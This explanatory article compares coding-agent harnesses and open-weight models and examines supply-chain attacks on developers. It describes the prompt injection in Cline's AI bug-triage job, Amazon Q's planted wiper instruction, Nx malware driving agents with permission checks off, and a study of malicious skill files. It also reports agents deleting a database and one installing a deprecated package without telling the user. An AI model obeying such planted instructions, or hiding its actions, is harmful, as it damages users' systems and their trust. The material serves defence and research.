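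The harness had more effect on cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Codex sent less than half as much text as Claude Code and finished in half the time. imec reports a cost of $0.35 or $0.70 per solved task, but those figures fit the cost per attempted task. During the test, an update to Claude Code also broke its reuse of earlier computation, and the share of text that the server could reuse fell from 97% to 30% until Anthropic fixed the fault.

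imec did not include OpenCode. AI Central's *Escape Velocity* describes a LogRocket test in which OpenCode and Claude Code did the same job with Claude Opus 4.6. OpenCode finished in seven minutes without a mistake, while Claude Code took 14 minutes and made two design errors along the way. AI Central concludes that the harness determines the outcome when the model is the same. That is far too strong a conclusion from one task, especially as both agents' final code passed the checks. A separate test by Builder.io found OpenCode 78% slower at processing tokens.

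### How much the model adds

The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes an index of coding agents that averages three tests. The company's *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists 66 terminal tasks, 124 questions about existing code, and 132 changes to real open-source projects, which are graded on whether a maintainer would accept them. Each agent attempts every task three times. *Claude Code vs. OpenCode*, also from Artificial Analysis, uses the November version of the index to compare Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in Claude Code with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in OpenCode. A model's effort setting controls how much it reasons.

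| Agent | Index | Code changes (FrontierCode) | Terminal jobs (Terminal-Bench 4.1) | Questions (SWE-Atlas) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Fable 5.2, extra-high effort | 58 | 49 | 64 | 62 | $15.47 |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.2, high effort | 58 | 49 | 64 | 62 | $7.51 |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.2, medium effort | 53 | 36 | 60 | 64 | $2.89 |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.2, low effort | 48 | 31 | 53 | 60 | $2.49 |
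| OpenCode, GLM-5.3, maximum effort | 40 | 21 | 40 | 59 | $5.41 |

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex scored 53, according to Artificial Analysis' *Codex vs. OpenCode*.

The index compares Claude Code and OpenCode running different models, so it can't separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. Since imec found only small differences between harnesses, most of the 18-point gap probably comes from the model. Artificial Analysis plans to run GLM-5.3-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna in several harnesses, which should give a better answer, but its *Coding Agent Benchmarks* still marked that comparison "coming soon" in late November.

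GLM-5.3 answers questions about code almost as well as Fable 5.2 but is much worse at writing changes that a maintainer would accept. Fable 5.2 on low effort scored eight points higher at less than half the cost, because GLM-5.3 used nearly eleven times as many tokens per task. An earlier version of the index, in Artificial Analysis' *Codex 与 Opencode*, showed a similar result. GLM-5.3 in OpenCode cost $4.24 a task, while GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex scored higher for $1.04. The comparison is somewhat unfavourable to GLM-5.3, which ran at its most expensive setting.

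Open-weight models do better on other tests. The testing firm vals.ai ran every model through the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.1, an older and easier version. Tom's Hardware reports that GLM-5.2 scored almost as high as Claude Opus 4.7 and about four points below Opus 4.8, at less than a fifth of the cost per test. In a benchmark of jobs for the web framework Ruby on Rails, Kimi K3 solved 90% and Claude Opus 5 solved 92%, a difference of one run out of the 63 that Ruby on Rails (2026) reports for each model. Ruby on Rails (2026) added Qwen3.8-27B, the model that fits on a gaming card, in September, and it scored 76%. A model running on a developer's own machine can already do much of the work in routine web development.

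GLM-5.3 is no longer the best open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. GLM-5.3 in OpenCode scored 40% on the same version.

### How many months behind

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured in days how far open-weight models trail closed ones. For each open-weight model, it found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high on a general index from Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days (about three months) before December 3. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days (about six months) earlier. The leading closed model, Fable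 5.2, scored 368.

The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The lag at release has not shrunk steadily. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on November 4. Raschka also notes that the closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

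Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

These averages may be too generous, because developers can tune models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi made a similar argument about that model, estimating that it was at least four months behind and more likely six. Artificial Analysis' results fit this pattern, since GLM-5.3 did worst on FrontierCode, whose tasks are private. But FrontierCode also tests a different skill, so secrecy may not be the reason.

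These figures describe models that need a data centre, so a developer who runs the model herself is further behind than any of them suggests. In Mozilla's September report, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, and the best that fits on a single processor scored 40, 23 points below the top. The single-processor figure looks too low, since imec cites a score of 52 for Qwen3.8-27B, which it ran on one H200. Mozilla may have had a smaller processor in mind.

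### OpenCode's users and revenue

Most public information about OpenCode's size comes from its founders. Huxiu's *1300万月活、近6000万美元ARR* (2026) collects their interviews. They released the program in June 2025 with a team of four, and it had 650,000 monthly users by December. The number rose to 2.5 million in January, when Anthropic's block made OpenCode famous, and to about 13 million by the end of June 2026. In September, OpenCode claimed more than 16 million.

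OpenCode makes money by selling access to models. The founders said its pay-as-you-go service was bringing in $38 million to $40 million a year at the latest weekly rate. About 160,000 monthly subscribers added $18 million a year, a plausible figure for a $10 plan. The total of nearly $60 million is about 2% of what Claude Code was earning in February. Only about one in eighty monthly users had a subscription, though many others pay a model provider directly.

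OpenCode's chief executive, Jay V, put weekly users at 4.6 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*. If that is right, only about a third of monthly users opened the program in a given week, which is low for a tool that people use at work. The monthly count is also uncertain. Amplifying's *OpenCode* recorded a company claim of 7.5 million on June 7, so either the count rose by more than 70% in just over three weeks or the 7.5 million figure was already out of date.

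The founders also reported seven trillion tokens a day, up from about 300 billion at the start of the year and more than the roughly six trillion that passed through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. Token counts measure computing more than work done, because an agent keeps resending its conversation. In imec's test, Claude Code sent Qwen about seven million tokens for each task. At that rate, seven trillion tokens would cover about a million tasks a day, so many of OpenCode's users must ask for little or nothing on a typical day.

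Outside download counts show that OpenCode is popular, but not how many people use it. Amplifying records an average of 3.7 million npm downloads a week in the four weeks to November 8. That figure may include repeat downloads by automated build systems, and it leaves out version 2, which uses a new package, and copies installed without npm. Amplifying lists 10.3 million weekly downloads and more than five million weekly users for Codex, or about two downloads per user. OpenCode claims more weekly users than it has weekly downloads, so no fixed ratio converts downloads into users.

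GitHub stars are an even weaker measure of use, because anyone with an account can add one without installing the software. OpenCode gained 18,000 stars in the two weeks after Anthropic's block, according to AI Central, but these reflect attention, and perhaps anger at Anthropic, as much as use. By autumn OpenCode had 210,000 stars.

Amplifying also searches public code on GitHub for changes credited to OpenCode, and estimated 4,664 in the week to November 8. The estimate must miss nearly all of OpenCode's use, since most companies keep their code private and users can leave the credit out. In a small October sample, one project accounted for 46 of 81 changes.

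Co-founder Dax Raad thinks OpenCode could have been half as good and just as successful, because it was the open-source option that worked with every model. imec's results make this plausible, because if harnesses solve about the same number of tasks, people have reason to choose one for its price or for the freedom to change models.

Mozilla found that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August had open weights, and that Chinese companies had built seven of them. But the Linux Foundation reported that closed models accounted for 96% of spending on models there from May to September 2025. The periods differ, but open-weight models evidently have a far smaller share of revenue than of tokens.

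### Conditions in the licences for weights

Licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 give a student and a cloud company the same rights. Some model makers use these licences unchanged, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3-Flash. Others add conditions that depend on who uses the weights and how much money they make. According to BestHub, MiniMax, another Chinese company, lists the uses of its M2.7 model that remain free, including personal coding and non-profit research.

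A maker can also delay releasing a model's weights. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 at its August launch because of cybersecurity risk, so people could at first use the model only through Z.ai.

Moonshot's licences have become stricter. In July 2025, Moonshot released Kimi K2 under the MIT licence with one extra condition, that the largest commercial products display the model's name. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, points out that Moonshot no longer calls the K3 licence a modified MIT licence, and describes the model as open weight while avoiding the term "open source".

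The K3 licence, which Moonshot AI publishes with the weights, lets anyone use, change, sell and redistribute the model, subject to two main conditions. First, a company that offers "Model as a Service" must reach an agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its group has more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 months. "Model as a Service" means giving outsiders access to a language model and meaningful control over its inputs, for example through an API. Second, a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display "Kimi K3". Metro Libre reports that K3.1 Pro has the same thresholds.

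Neither condition applies to purely internal use, or to companies that use K3 through Moonshot or one of its certified partners. Products that only build the model into particular features or harnesses don't count as Model as a Service, and neither does passing requests to a model that someone else hosts.

| Use of Kimi K3 | Agreement with Moonshot | Display the name |
|---|---|---|
| A developer runs it in OpenCode on her own server | No | No |
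| A bank uses it only for internal tools | No | No |
| A start-up with $5 million in annual revenue sells API access | No | No |
| A cloud company with $50 million in annual revenue hosts it and sells API access | Yes | Only above the second threshold |
| A code editor earning $30 million a month hosts it for its own features | No | Yes |
| The same editor uses a certified partner | No | No |

OpenCode can offer K3 without an agreement as long as it only relays requests to a host. If it served K3 from its own machines, it would need an agreement once its revenue over 12 months passed $20 million.

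In *Kimi's Tightrope*, Graham and Xu call the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. They expect Moonshot to collect a share of the revenue, and warn that this gives the US government a new way to restrict the model. The agreements may also limit price competition. Willison found that seven companies were already offering K3 through OpenRouter on the day Moonshot released the weights, and that most charged the same as Moonshot.

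The first condition covers any company that sells access to language models, even if it never resells K3. Internal use is exempt only if no output reaches outsiders. A large cloud company whose programmers use K3 in a coding agent to write software for customers might therefore need an agreement, because those customers would receive K3's output.

K2's display rule applies when a product "is used for" a commercial service. In *A new kind of badgeware license?*, posted to an Open Source Initiative mailing list, Duan (2025) asked whether that includes cleaning data with Kimi to train another model. K3's licence contains the same phrase, with no explanation.

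### Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5

On March 19, 2026, Cursor launched Composer 2, a coding model that it presented as its own but had built by further training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to *Cursor’s Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained*, people noticed an abbreviation of Kimi's name in a model identifier, and the discussion drew millions of views.

K2.5 had the same display rule as K2. Cursor's reported revenue of more than $2 billion a year is about $167 million a month, over eight times the threshold. On the licence's wording alone, Cursor should have displayed "Kimi K2.5" prominently in its interface, and a mention in a blog post would not have been enough.

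In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said the company used K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an "authorized commercial partnership". Moonshot did not accuse Cursor of a breach. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that it was "a miss" not to name Kimi from the start, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*.

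The partnership probably settled the legal question, because a copyright holder can offer a customer different terms from those in its public licence. Moonshot did not say in its statement whether the agreement waived the display rule. The K3 licence, which followed four months later, explicitly exempts certified partners, so a company in Cursor's position could now leave out Kimi's name if its host were a certified partner. Its customers then could not tell from the interface which model they were using.

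## The compromised Cline release and other attacks on developers' machines

A developer who runs OpenCode with a downloaded model no longer depends on an AI company, but still depends on the people who publish the program and its updates. On February 17, 2026, an unknown person published an unauthorized version of Cline, another open-source coding agent. For about eight hours, anyone who installed Cline's command-line program from npm also got OpenClaw without asking for it. This was a supply-chain attack, which reaches users through software or updates they already trust.

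### How Cline lost control of its releases

On December 21, 2025, Cline's team set up an automated job in which Claude read and answered each new bug report on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and Claude could run commands while dealing with it. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account of the incident, compares this to letting every GitHub user run commands in that job. The job could not publish anything, but it shared storage with another job that could. A prompt injection in a bug report could therefore lead to a release under Cline's name.

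The security researcher Adnan Khan discovered the weakness in late December and reported it on January 1 through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) lists three more attempts to reach Cline over the next five weeks, including a message to its chief executive. He received only a ticket number. He published his findings on February 9, and Cline removed the job within 30 minutes.

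Cline then began replacing the credentials that an attacker might have stolen, but the team deleted the wrong npm credential. The management page they used to check their work showed no active credentials because it didn't list the one that still worked. On February 10, an anonymous person emailed Khan to say they held working credentials for Cline, and Khan told Cline. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked everything. Six days later, somebody used the remaining npm credential to publish version 2.3.0.

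That version differed from the previous one only in its version number and an added instruction to install OpenClaw. In *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, an analysis for the security company StepSecurity, Likhith (2026) puts the number of downloads at about 4,000, some of them probably automated. Cline published a clean version, revoked the right credential and stopped using AI to sort bug reports. It also admitted to Khan that he had been right to doubt the first repair.

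Nobody appears to have misused the copies of OpenClaw installed that day, but a program that can run commands and read files is a risk on a computer whose owner doesn't know it is there. Rizwan writes that OpenClaw is legitimate software and poses no security risk. Likhith calls it an unusually valuable thing for an attacker to plant, because it has wide access to the machine and can keep running after the user removes Cline.

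The attacker could also have obtained the credentials for Cline's editor extension. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) notes that the extension had more than five million installations, many of which would have updated automatically. Cline replaced those credentials correctly on February 9, and its audit found no unauthorised version of the extension. The timing of some suspicious failures in Cline's release job suggests that the attacker had the credentials by early February. If so, the attacker could have done far more harm over several days but did not.

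The attacker may have been a bug hunter. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) reconstructs the attack from public GitHub records, including a bug report that had since disappeared. An account with a name imitating GitHub's automation filed that report on January 28, twelve days before Khan went public. Khan had been testing the weakness on a public copy of the project, and Bargury thinks the attacker discovered the weakness there. The same account had just tried to break into a test project that another company had set up for bug hunters. Bargury concludes that the February release was probably a demonstration, which fits its harmless content, but nobody has publicly identified the attacker.

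### Amazon Q and Nx

Seven months earlier, an outsider had inserted a much more hostile instruction into Amazon's Q Developer, a coding assistant for the editor Visual Studio Code. The person told 404 Media that they had proposed a change to the extension's public repository on July 13, 2025, and received administrator credentials "on a silver platter", according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025). Four days later, Amazon released version 1.84.0, which contained text telling the assistant to wipe the user's computer and delete their cloud resources.

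AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) confirms that a credential in Amazon's build system had overly broad permissions and that the malicious code went into the release automatically. The code reached users but could not run because of a syntax error. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reports that the hacker claimed to have made it defective on purpose, to expose what they called Amazon's AI "security theater". Amazon found no damage to customers. SC Media's figure of 964,000 installations is the extension's total since its launch, and AWS has not said how many people received the tampered version.

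The following month, attackers stole data from thousands of developers through Nx, a tool for building and testing software. Its packages get more than five million downloads a week, according to Kaspersky's *Serious NX build compromise*. On August 26, 2025, the attackers used a stolen publishing credential to release versions that searched developers' machines for keys, credentials and cryptocurrency wallets, then posted what they found in public GitHub repositories. The malicious versions were available for four hours according to *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's account (Strumpflohner, 2025), and for just over five according to *GHSA-cxm3-wv7p-598c* (Harel, 2025).

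A second wave began on August 28. Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* reports that over about 48 hours, the attackers logged in with stolen GitHub credentials and made their victims' private repositories public. They exposed at least 6,700 repositories, according to TAG Security's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Leading to Credentials Leak*, and some contained further passwords and keys.

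The Nx malware also used coding agents that its victims had already installed. It started Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Amazon Q with permission checks switched off and used the agent to search for secrets, according to Snyk. Harel calls this the first known attack to use AI command-line tools this way. It is unclear how much the agents contributed, because the malware was already running under the developer's account and could have searched the same files itself.

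| | Amazon Q | Nx | Cline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered release | July 17, 2025 | August 26, 2025 | February 17, 2026 |
| Time until withdrawal or warning | Six days until AWS's public warning | Four to five hours | Eight hours |
| Known reach | Not published | Thousands of developers | About 4,000 downloads |
| What the added code did | Told the assistant to delete files and cloud resources, but could not run | Stole keys and credentials | Installed OpenClaw |
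| Outcome | No known damage | At least 6,700 private repositories exposed | No known misuse |

### Whether openness helped the attackers

In each of these cases, the attackers targeted the accounts and automated jobs that a project uses to release its software, not a flaw in the agent's published source code. Developers of closed programs also use such accounts and jobs. Anthropic published Claude Code on npm, for example, so someone who stole the right credential could have tampered with it in the same way.

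Openness did give attackers a way in, because public projects accept bug reports and proposed changes from strangers. At Cline, anyone could also read how the team had configured Claude. But a project can accept reports from the public without letting an agent that runs commands read them. Because Amazon's extension was open source, other people maintained forks of it, and AWS had to warn them that their copies might contain the malicious code.

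The same openness helped defenders. Khan could study Cline's automated jobs without asking for permission, and he noticed suspicious failures in its release job by checking the public logs. After the Amazon Q attack, the security company Wiz examined the build settings of public repositories and found a weakness in four AWS projects, including a widely used JavaScript toolkit, according to Techzine's *CodeBreach enables takeover of AWS GitHub repositories*. Wiz's *CodeBreach* describes the weakness as similar to the one behind the Amazon Q attack and says AWS fixed it promptly.

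At Cline, openness helped both sides, and the company's slow response decided the outcome. Khan's first report arrived 27 days before the attacker struck. If Cline had acted on it within three weeks, the public test copy would have been useless. Openness made no visible difference to which agents the Nx malware used, since it launched the closed Claude Code as readily as the open-source Gemini CLI.

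### Malicious skill files

An attacker can also reach an agent through its skills, the reusable instructions that developers download from public collections or copy between projects. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, tested how two agents respond when a skill contains a harmful command.

The team took 471 commands from a public library that security staff use to rehearse attacks. Six language models each wrote a harmless-sounding description for every command, producing 2,826 skill files. Each file presented its command as a required step before any coding. The researchers placed each file in a project and asked the agent to build a simple web app, approving every action in advance and limiting each run to 120 seconds. They tested Gemini CLI with Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen Code with Qwen3-Coder-Plus, and got usable records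 from 5,629 runs.

| | Gemini CLI | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|
| Usable runs | 2,816 | 2,813 |
| Agent accepted the harmful command | 95.5–96.1% | 71.6–74.0% |
| Same, for commands that send data out | 95.5% | 38.5% |
| Agent recognised the command as unsafe and refused | 17 runs | 95 runs |

"Accepted" here means the agent wrote that it would run the command or had done so. The researchers could confirm in only one of the 5,629 cases that a command ran. They plausibly attribute this to the time limit and the restricted test environment, but the percentages still measure willingness to run the commands, not damage.

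Three small language models judged the transcripts by majority vote. They disagreed about Qwen Code, which often mentioned the harmful step and then moved on without saying clearly what it would do. One judge's votes alone gave Qwen Code a rate of 22%, and another's gave 95%. A member of the team then read 220 of the disputed transcripts without seeing the votes, and the resulting estimates of 95.5% for Gemini CLI and 70.9% for Qwen Code were close to the majority's.

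The agents explicitly refused on safety grounds in 2% of all runs. When they did not accept the command, they had mostly overlooked it or carried on with the web app. Qwen Code also skipped the step in 74 runs because the step had nothing to do with the app. An agent that avoids one attack through inattention gives little assurance that it will resist the next.

The study tested only two agents, so the cause of the difference between them is hard to identify. Qwen Code began as a fork of Gemini CLI, so the harnesses have much in common and the models are the likelier cause, but the study didn't test this by swapping the models. It also didn't test Claude Code or Codex. Claude models resisted almost every attack in Trajectory Labs' anti-injection tests, but those results don't show how Claude Code would have done here, because an agent has more reason to obey a skill in its own project than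 an instruction buried in a web page.

The study is also limited by its short task. Two minutes is enough for an agent to read a skill and decide what to do, but in a job lasting hours it might notice the danger later, or come across the instruction again and obey. The study also didn't include a person who could refuse the command, though Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts suggests that many people would have approved it. All the files used the same pretext, so an attacker with a more convincing one might succeed more often.

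Yang and colleagues cite a survey that confirmed 157 of 98,380 public skills as malicious, or about one in 630. Snyk reports that 36% of the skills on sites such as ClawHub contain security flaws, but most of these are presumably mistakes.

### Damage without an attacker

Agents can cause the same kinds of harm by accident. Yang and colleagues mention reports that an agent wiped a database at Replit, a company that sells its own coding agent, and that AI tools misconfigured systems in Amazon's cloud. The Guardian reported in February 2026 that such tools had caused two outages at Amazon's cloud service in the previous year.

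This can happen without anyone tricking the agent, if it misunderstands what the task requires and has permission to act on that mistake. Tools that look for malicious text won't help, because there is none. Limiting what the agent can reach works whether the agent was tricked or mistaken, but the limits have to cover whatever the agent could damage. A sandbox on a developer's laptop does not protect a live database elsewhere if the agent has a working password for it.

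### What isolation protects

*Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) sets out one of the more complete designs for isolation. The three researchers, who work at a German research centre, want agents to run for long periods without supervision. They doubt that approval prompts can make this safe, because most developers eventually choose "allow all". Lists of forbidden commands also fail, since an agent barred from using a program can often write a script with the same effect. The researchers also argue, correctly, that an attacker who tricks one model may trick a second one monitoring it, but Anthropic's automated check still stopped many more dangerous commands than people did.

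The open-source program Terok treats a coding agent and everything it produces as untrusted. It runs OpenCode, Claude Code, Codex and other agents unmodified, with four protections around them.

The agent works in a container, an enclosed environment with its own files, where it can install software and run any command without touching the rest of the computer. A firewall blocks outgoing connections except to addresses the user has allowed. The agent works on a separate copy of the project's main repository, and the user reviews the result before passing it on. Keys and passwords stay outside the container. When the agent contacts a model provider, a program outside the container adds the key to the request, so the agent never has access to the key.

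If a developer had installed the tampered Nx inside such a container, the malware would have found her project but not her cryptocurrency wallet or her other work. The firewall might still have let the malware send the project out, because the malware posted stolen data to GitHub, which many developers would have allowed. Hiding a key from the agent prevents the agent from copying it, but the agent can still misuse the service that the key opens.

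Terok leaves other gaps by design. It assumes that the agent can't break out of its container and that the host computer is secure. The model's provider can still read the code and send the agent harmful commands. Users must also spot malicious code when they review the agent's work, which Vyskočil and colleagues concede is not trivial when the code is well hidden. Their paper describes how Terok works but reports no tests against attacks.

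Claude read Cline's bug reports on a temporary machine that had no permission to change Cline's code. But the machine shared storage with the release job, which was enough to break the isolation between them.

Asking users whether they trust a project is a weaker barrier, because people routinely say yes to start work. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) disclosed a flaw that let a malicious project run commands on an Amazon Q user's computer once the user had marked the project as trusted.

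### Narrow credentials and signed releases

A credential is less useful to a thief if it permits only what the job requires. Amazon's build system needed to read code and run tests, but its credential could also change the code, which the attacker exploited. At Cline, the credentials for nightly test versions could also publish the main product. Khan advised the company to release the two under separate names, with separate credentials.

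Even the narrowest publishing credential can publish a bad version of one program, so its owner must also be able to cancel it reliably. Chen and colleagues reviewed 50 papers and found that research on agent security is strong on attacks but weak on day-to-day controls, including withdrawing permissions. Cline failed to cancel a credential properly, and now tests whether an old credential still works instead of relying on a management page.

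Signed releases let users check where a program came from. For each version, the publisher's build system issues a signed record tying the package to a particular state of the source code. Version 2.3.0 of Cline lacked the record that earlier releases had carried, and StepSecurity's monitoring system flagged the omission 14 minutes after the release appeared.

The downloads continued for almost eight hours anyway. Cline had adopted signed releases but had left the older kind of credential working, and npm accepted the unsigned version. An expert commenting in The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, says that projects should switch off the old method and that users should notice when a record goes missing. Cline has switched off the old method, but few individual users will notice a missing record unless their software checks for them.

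A signature also doesn't show that the code is safe. The Amazon Q attacker got the malicious text into Amazon's own repository, and Amazon's system built the release. A signed record of these facts would have been accurate and given users no reason for suspicion. A person checking each release might have caught the text, and the Nx team now requires manual approval before publishing anything.

Likhith recommends that companies wait, by default two days, before installing new versions. This would have kept out the tampered releases of Nx and Cline, which their makers withdrew within hours. It might not have helped with Amazon Q, where the public warning took six days. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, and it only works if somebody else examines the new version in the meantime.

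## OpenCode's security failures of October 2026

OpenCode fixed a serious flaw in September 2026 without publishing a security advisory. Software makers normally use advisories to identify urgent updates, which companies that delay installation need to know about. Pillar Security revealed the flaw on October 19. Two days earlier, OpenCode had warned some users of Console, its hosted service, that an intruder might have obtained their API keys.

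### A flaw in signing in to MCP servers

Some MCP servers run on the user's computer. The agent contacts others over the internet, and these remote servers may ask the user to sign in. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026) reports that in OpenCode versions 1.0.137 to 1.18.32, a hostile remote server could use the sign-in to run its own code on the user's computer, with the user's access to files and passwords. Pillar called the flaw critical and proposed a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

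The flaw affected only Windows and the Windows Subsystem for Linux, a feature for running Linux programs on Windows. To exploit it, an attacker needed control of a server that the developer had already added, and the developer had to start the sign-in. The server could have been safe when the developer added it, because an attacker might have taken it over later or acquired its web address from the previous owner.

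The weakness came from a widely used package that opens web pages in the user's browser. Someone had reported the risk in 2023 and the package's developers later fixed it, but OpenCode kept using an older version. Other agents had similar trouble with sign-ins. In September 2025, Veria Labs' *From MCP to Shell* showed that malicious MCP servers could also attack users of Claude Code and Gemini CLI, so the problem was not limited to OpenCode or open-source programs.

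### Whether a hostile server was OpenCode's problem

Pillar reported the flaw privately on August 29. Anomaly, which develops OpenCode, released the fix on September 28 in version 1.18.33. It described the change as a refactor, which normally means tidying code without altering what it does, and the release notes did not mention security. Pillar asked Anomaly to reconsider and give the flaw a public identifier. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anomaly replied that malicious MCP servers were "outside their threat model", the set of dangers a maker says its software should withstand.

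The reply was consistent with OpenCode's published policy, which treats malicious configuration files and the behaviour of external MCP servers as out of scope. This makes some sense, because an MCP server on the user's own computer can already run any code and doesn't need a flaw in OpenCode to do harm. No agent's maker could vouch for thousands of servers written by other people. Anthropic likewise tells Claude Code users that it does not security-audit or manage any MCP server, though it reviews those it lists in its directory.

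But Pillar's flaw involved remote servers. A developer who connects OpenCode to an online calendar accepts that the calendar company will see her requests and could send back false information. She has not agreed to let that company run programs on her computer, and it could do so only because of a fault in OpenCode. A browser maker would persuade few people if it excused a similar flaw by saying that users choose which websites to visit.

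Anomaly had treated a comparable flaw differently earlier in the year. That flaw, which let a malicious website run commands on a user's computer, received a public identifier and the maximum severity score of 10. BeyondMachines' *OpenCode patches critical RCE flaw in Web UI* could therefore advise people to update to version 1.1.10 as soon as possible.

The policy also relies on users knowing which servers they have trusted. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) reports that James Lagermann of the security company Corelight found a counterexample in the company's lab. An administrator had set an MCP server to run one fixed release, but over five weeks it ran with 15 different sets of supporting packages because the program that launched it kept fetching newer ones. Corelight then reviewed 35 servers and found that the recommended installation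 method for 23 of them could bring in new code in a similar way.

Corelight showed that users can prevent this. It froze five servers and all their supporting packages, and no package changed in 457 launches over two weeks. But frozen servers stop receiving security fixes, so somebody has to keep checking them.

Glow Labs, a security research group, studied coding sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested an abandoned MCP server. In 98% of them, the agent appeared to have taken the server's name from its model's training data, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026). One agent looked up the package, read that it was deprecated, and installed it anyway without telling the user. The study can't show how common the problem is, because Glow Labs selected only sessions that had it. Still, npm has recorded more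 than 17.3 million downloads of the abandoned packages since July 2025.

### Why companies need to hear about a fix

Few companies read the release notes of every program their employees use. Many rely on scanners that check installed versions against public lists of flaws, each identified by a CVE number. Anomaly did not request a CVE number for Pillar's flaw, so these scanners don't flag the vulnerable versions. Companies have to check the OpenCode version on each machine instead.

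Suppose a bank has 400 developers who use OpenCode on Windows. The bank installs routine updates once a quarter and urgent security fixes within three days. If Anomaly had published an advisory on September 28, the bank would have finished updating by October 1. Without one, the bank would have treated version 1.18.33 as a routine update and could have kept the vulnerable version until the end of the year, unless someone there happened to read about Pillar's report.

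Anomaly may have had good reason to say little at first, because attackers can also learn from an advisory that older versions are worth attacking. But silence protects users less when the program is open source, because attackers can compare the code of two versions and work out what the change was for, while a company that sees only the word "refactor" has no reason to look. A developer can also tell people to update and withhold the details for a few weeks. Anomaly still hadn't published an advisory when Pillar went public three weeks after the fix.

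People who installed every new version promptly were safe from September 28 onward, whether or not they knew about the flaw. The silence about it mainly hurt organisations that manage updates carefully.

### The breach of OpenCode Console

Console is OpenCode's optional service for teams. A company saves its OpenAI, Anthropic or Google API key there, and Console uses the key to forward employees' requests, so employees can use the models without seeing the key. On the night of October 16, an intruder reached an old OpenCode system and may have obtained some of these keys, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026).

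OpenCode emailed the affected users the next morning. The notice, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, described unauthorised access to "a legacy system that we were in the process of decommissioning" and said that saved keys "may have been exposed". OpenCode told users to revoke the keys with each provider and replace them. In a public post later that day, it said the breach affected 1.4% of Console users, all of whom had linked an outside provider. OpenCode did not say how many people that was.

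Co-founder Dax Raad stressed that the intruder had reached Console, "not OpenCode itself". The command-line and desktop programs store keys on the user's machine, and Raad said those keys "never come to us". Developers who used OpenCode without Console therefore had nothing to revoke. Console users had accepted some dependence on the company so that they could share one key.

Anyone with a stolen API key can use it at the owner's expense until the provider cancels it. Deleting the key from Console doesn't cancel it, and a budget set in Console has no effect on requests sent straight to the provider. A stolen subscription credential would stop working at the plan's limits, unless the owner had turned on extra usage. Anthropic had made OpenCode users switch from subscriptions to API keys in the spring, so a theft could now cost them more.

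Several people said strangers had already used their keys. One reported charges of $281 from OpenAI and $168 from Anthropic, and another reported a loss of $1,700. Two Reddit users claimed $400 of unauthorised use at Anthropic and about €200 at Google. These figures come from the users themselves, and OpenCode has not confirmed that anyone copied or used a key.

Losses from a single key can be far larger. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* describes a theft from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The thief used the key for three weeks. METR could not cap spending on it, and its researchers normally sent so many requests that the extra traffic was hard to notice.

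The security firm Safeguard advised Console users to set spending limits and to check with each provider that the old keys no longer worked. Cline had skipped the equivalent check in February, which left its attacker with a working credential.

Eilon Cohen, Pillar's head of security research, told Infosecurity Magazine that the breach and the MCP flaw were unrelated. OpenCode also handled them very differently.

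| | MCP sign-in flaw | Console breach |
|---|---|---|
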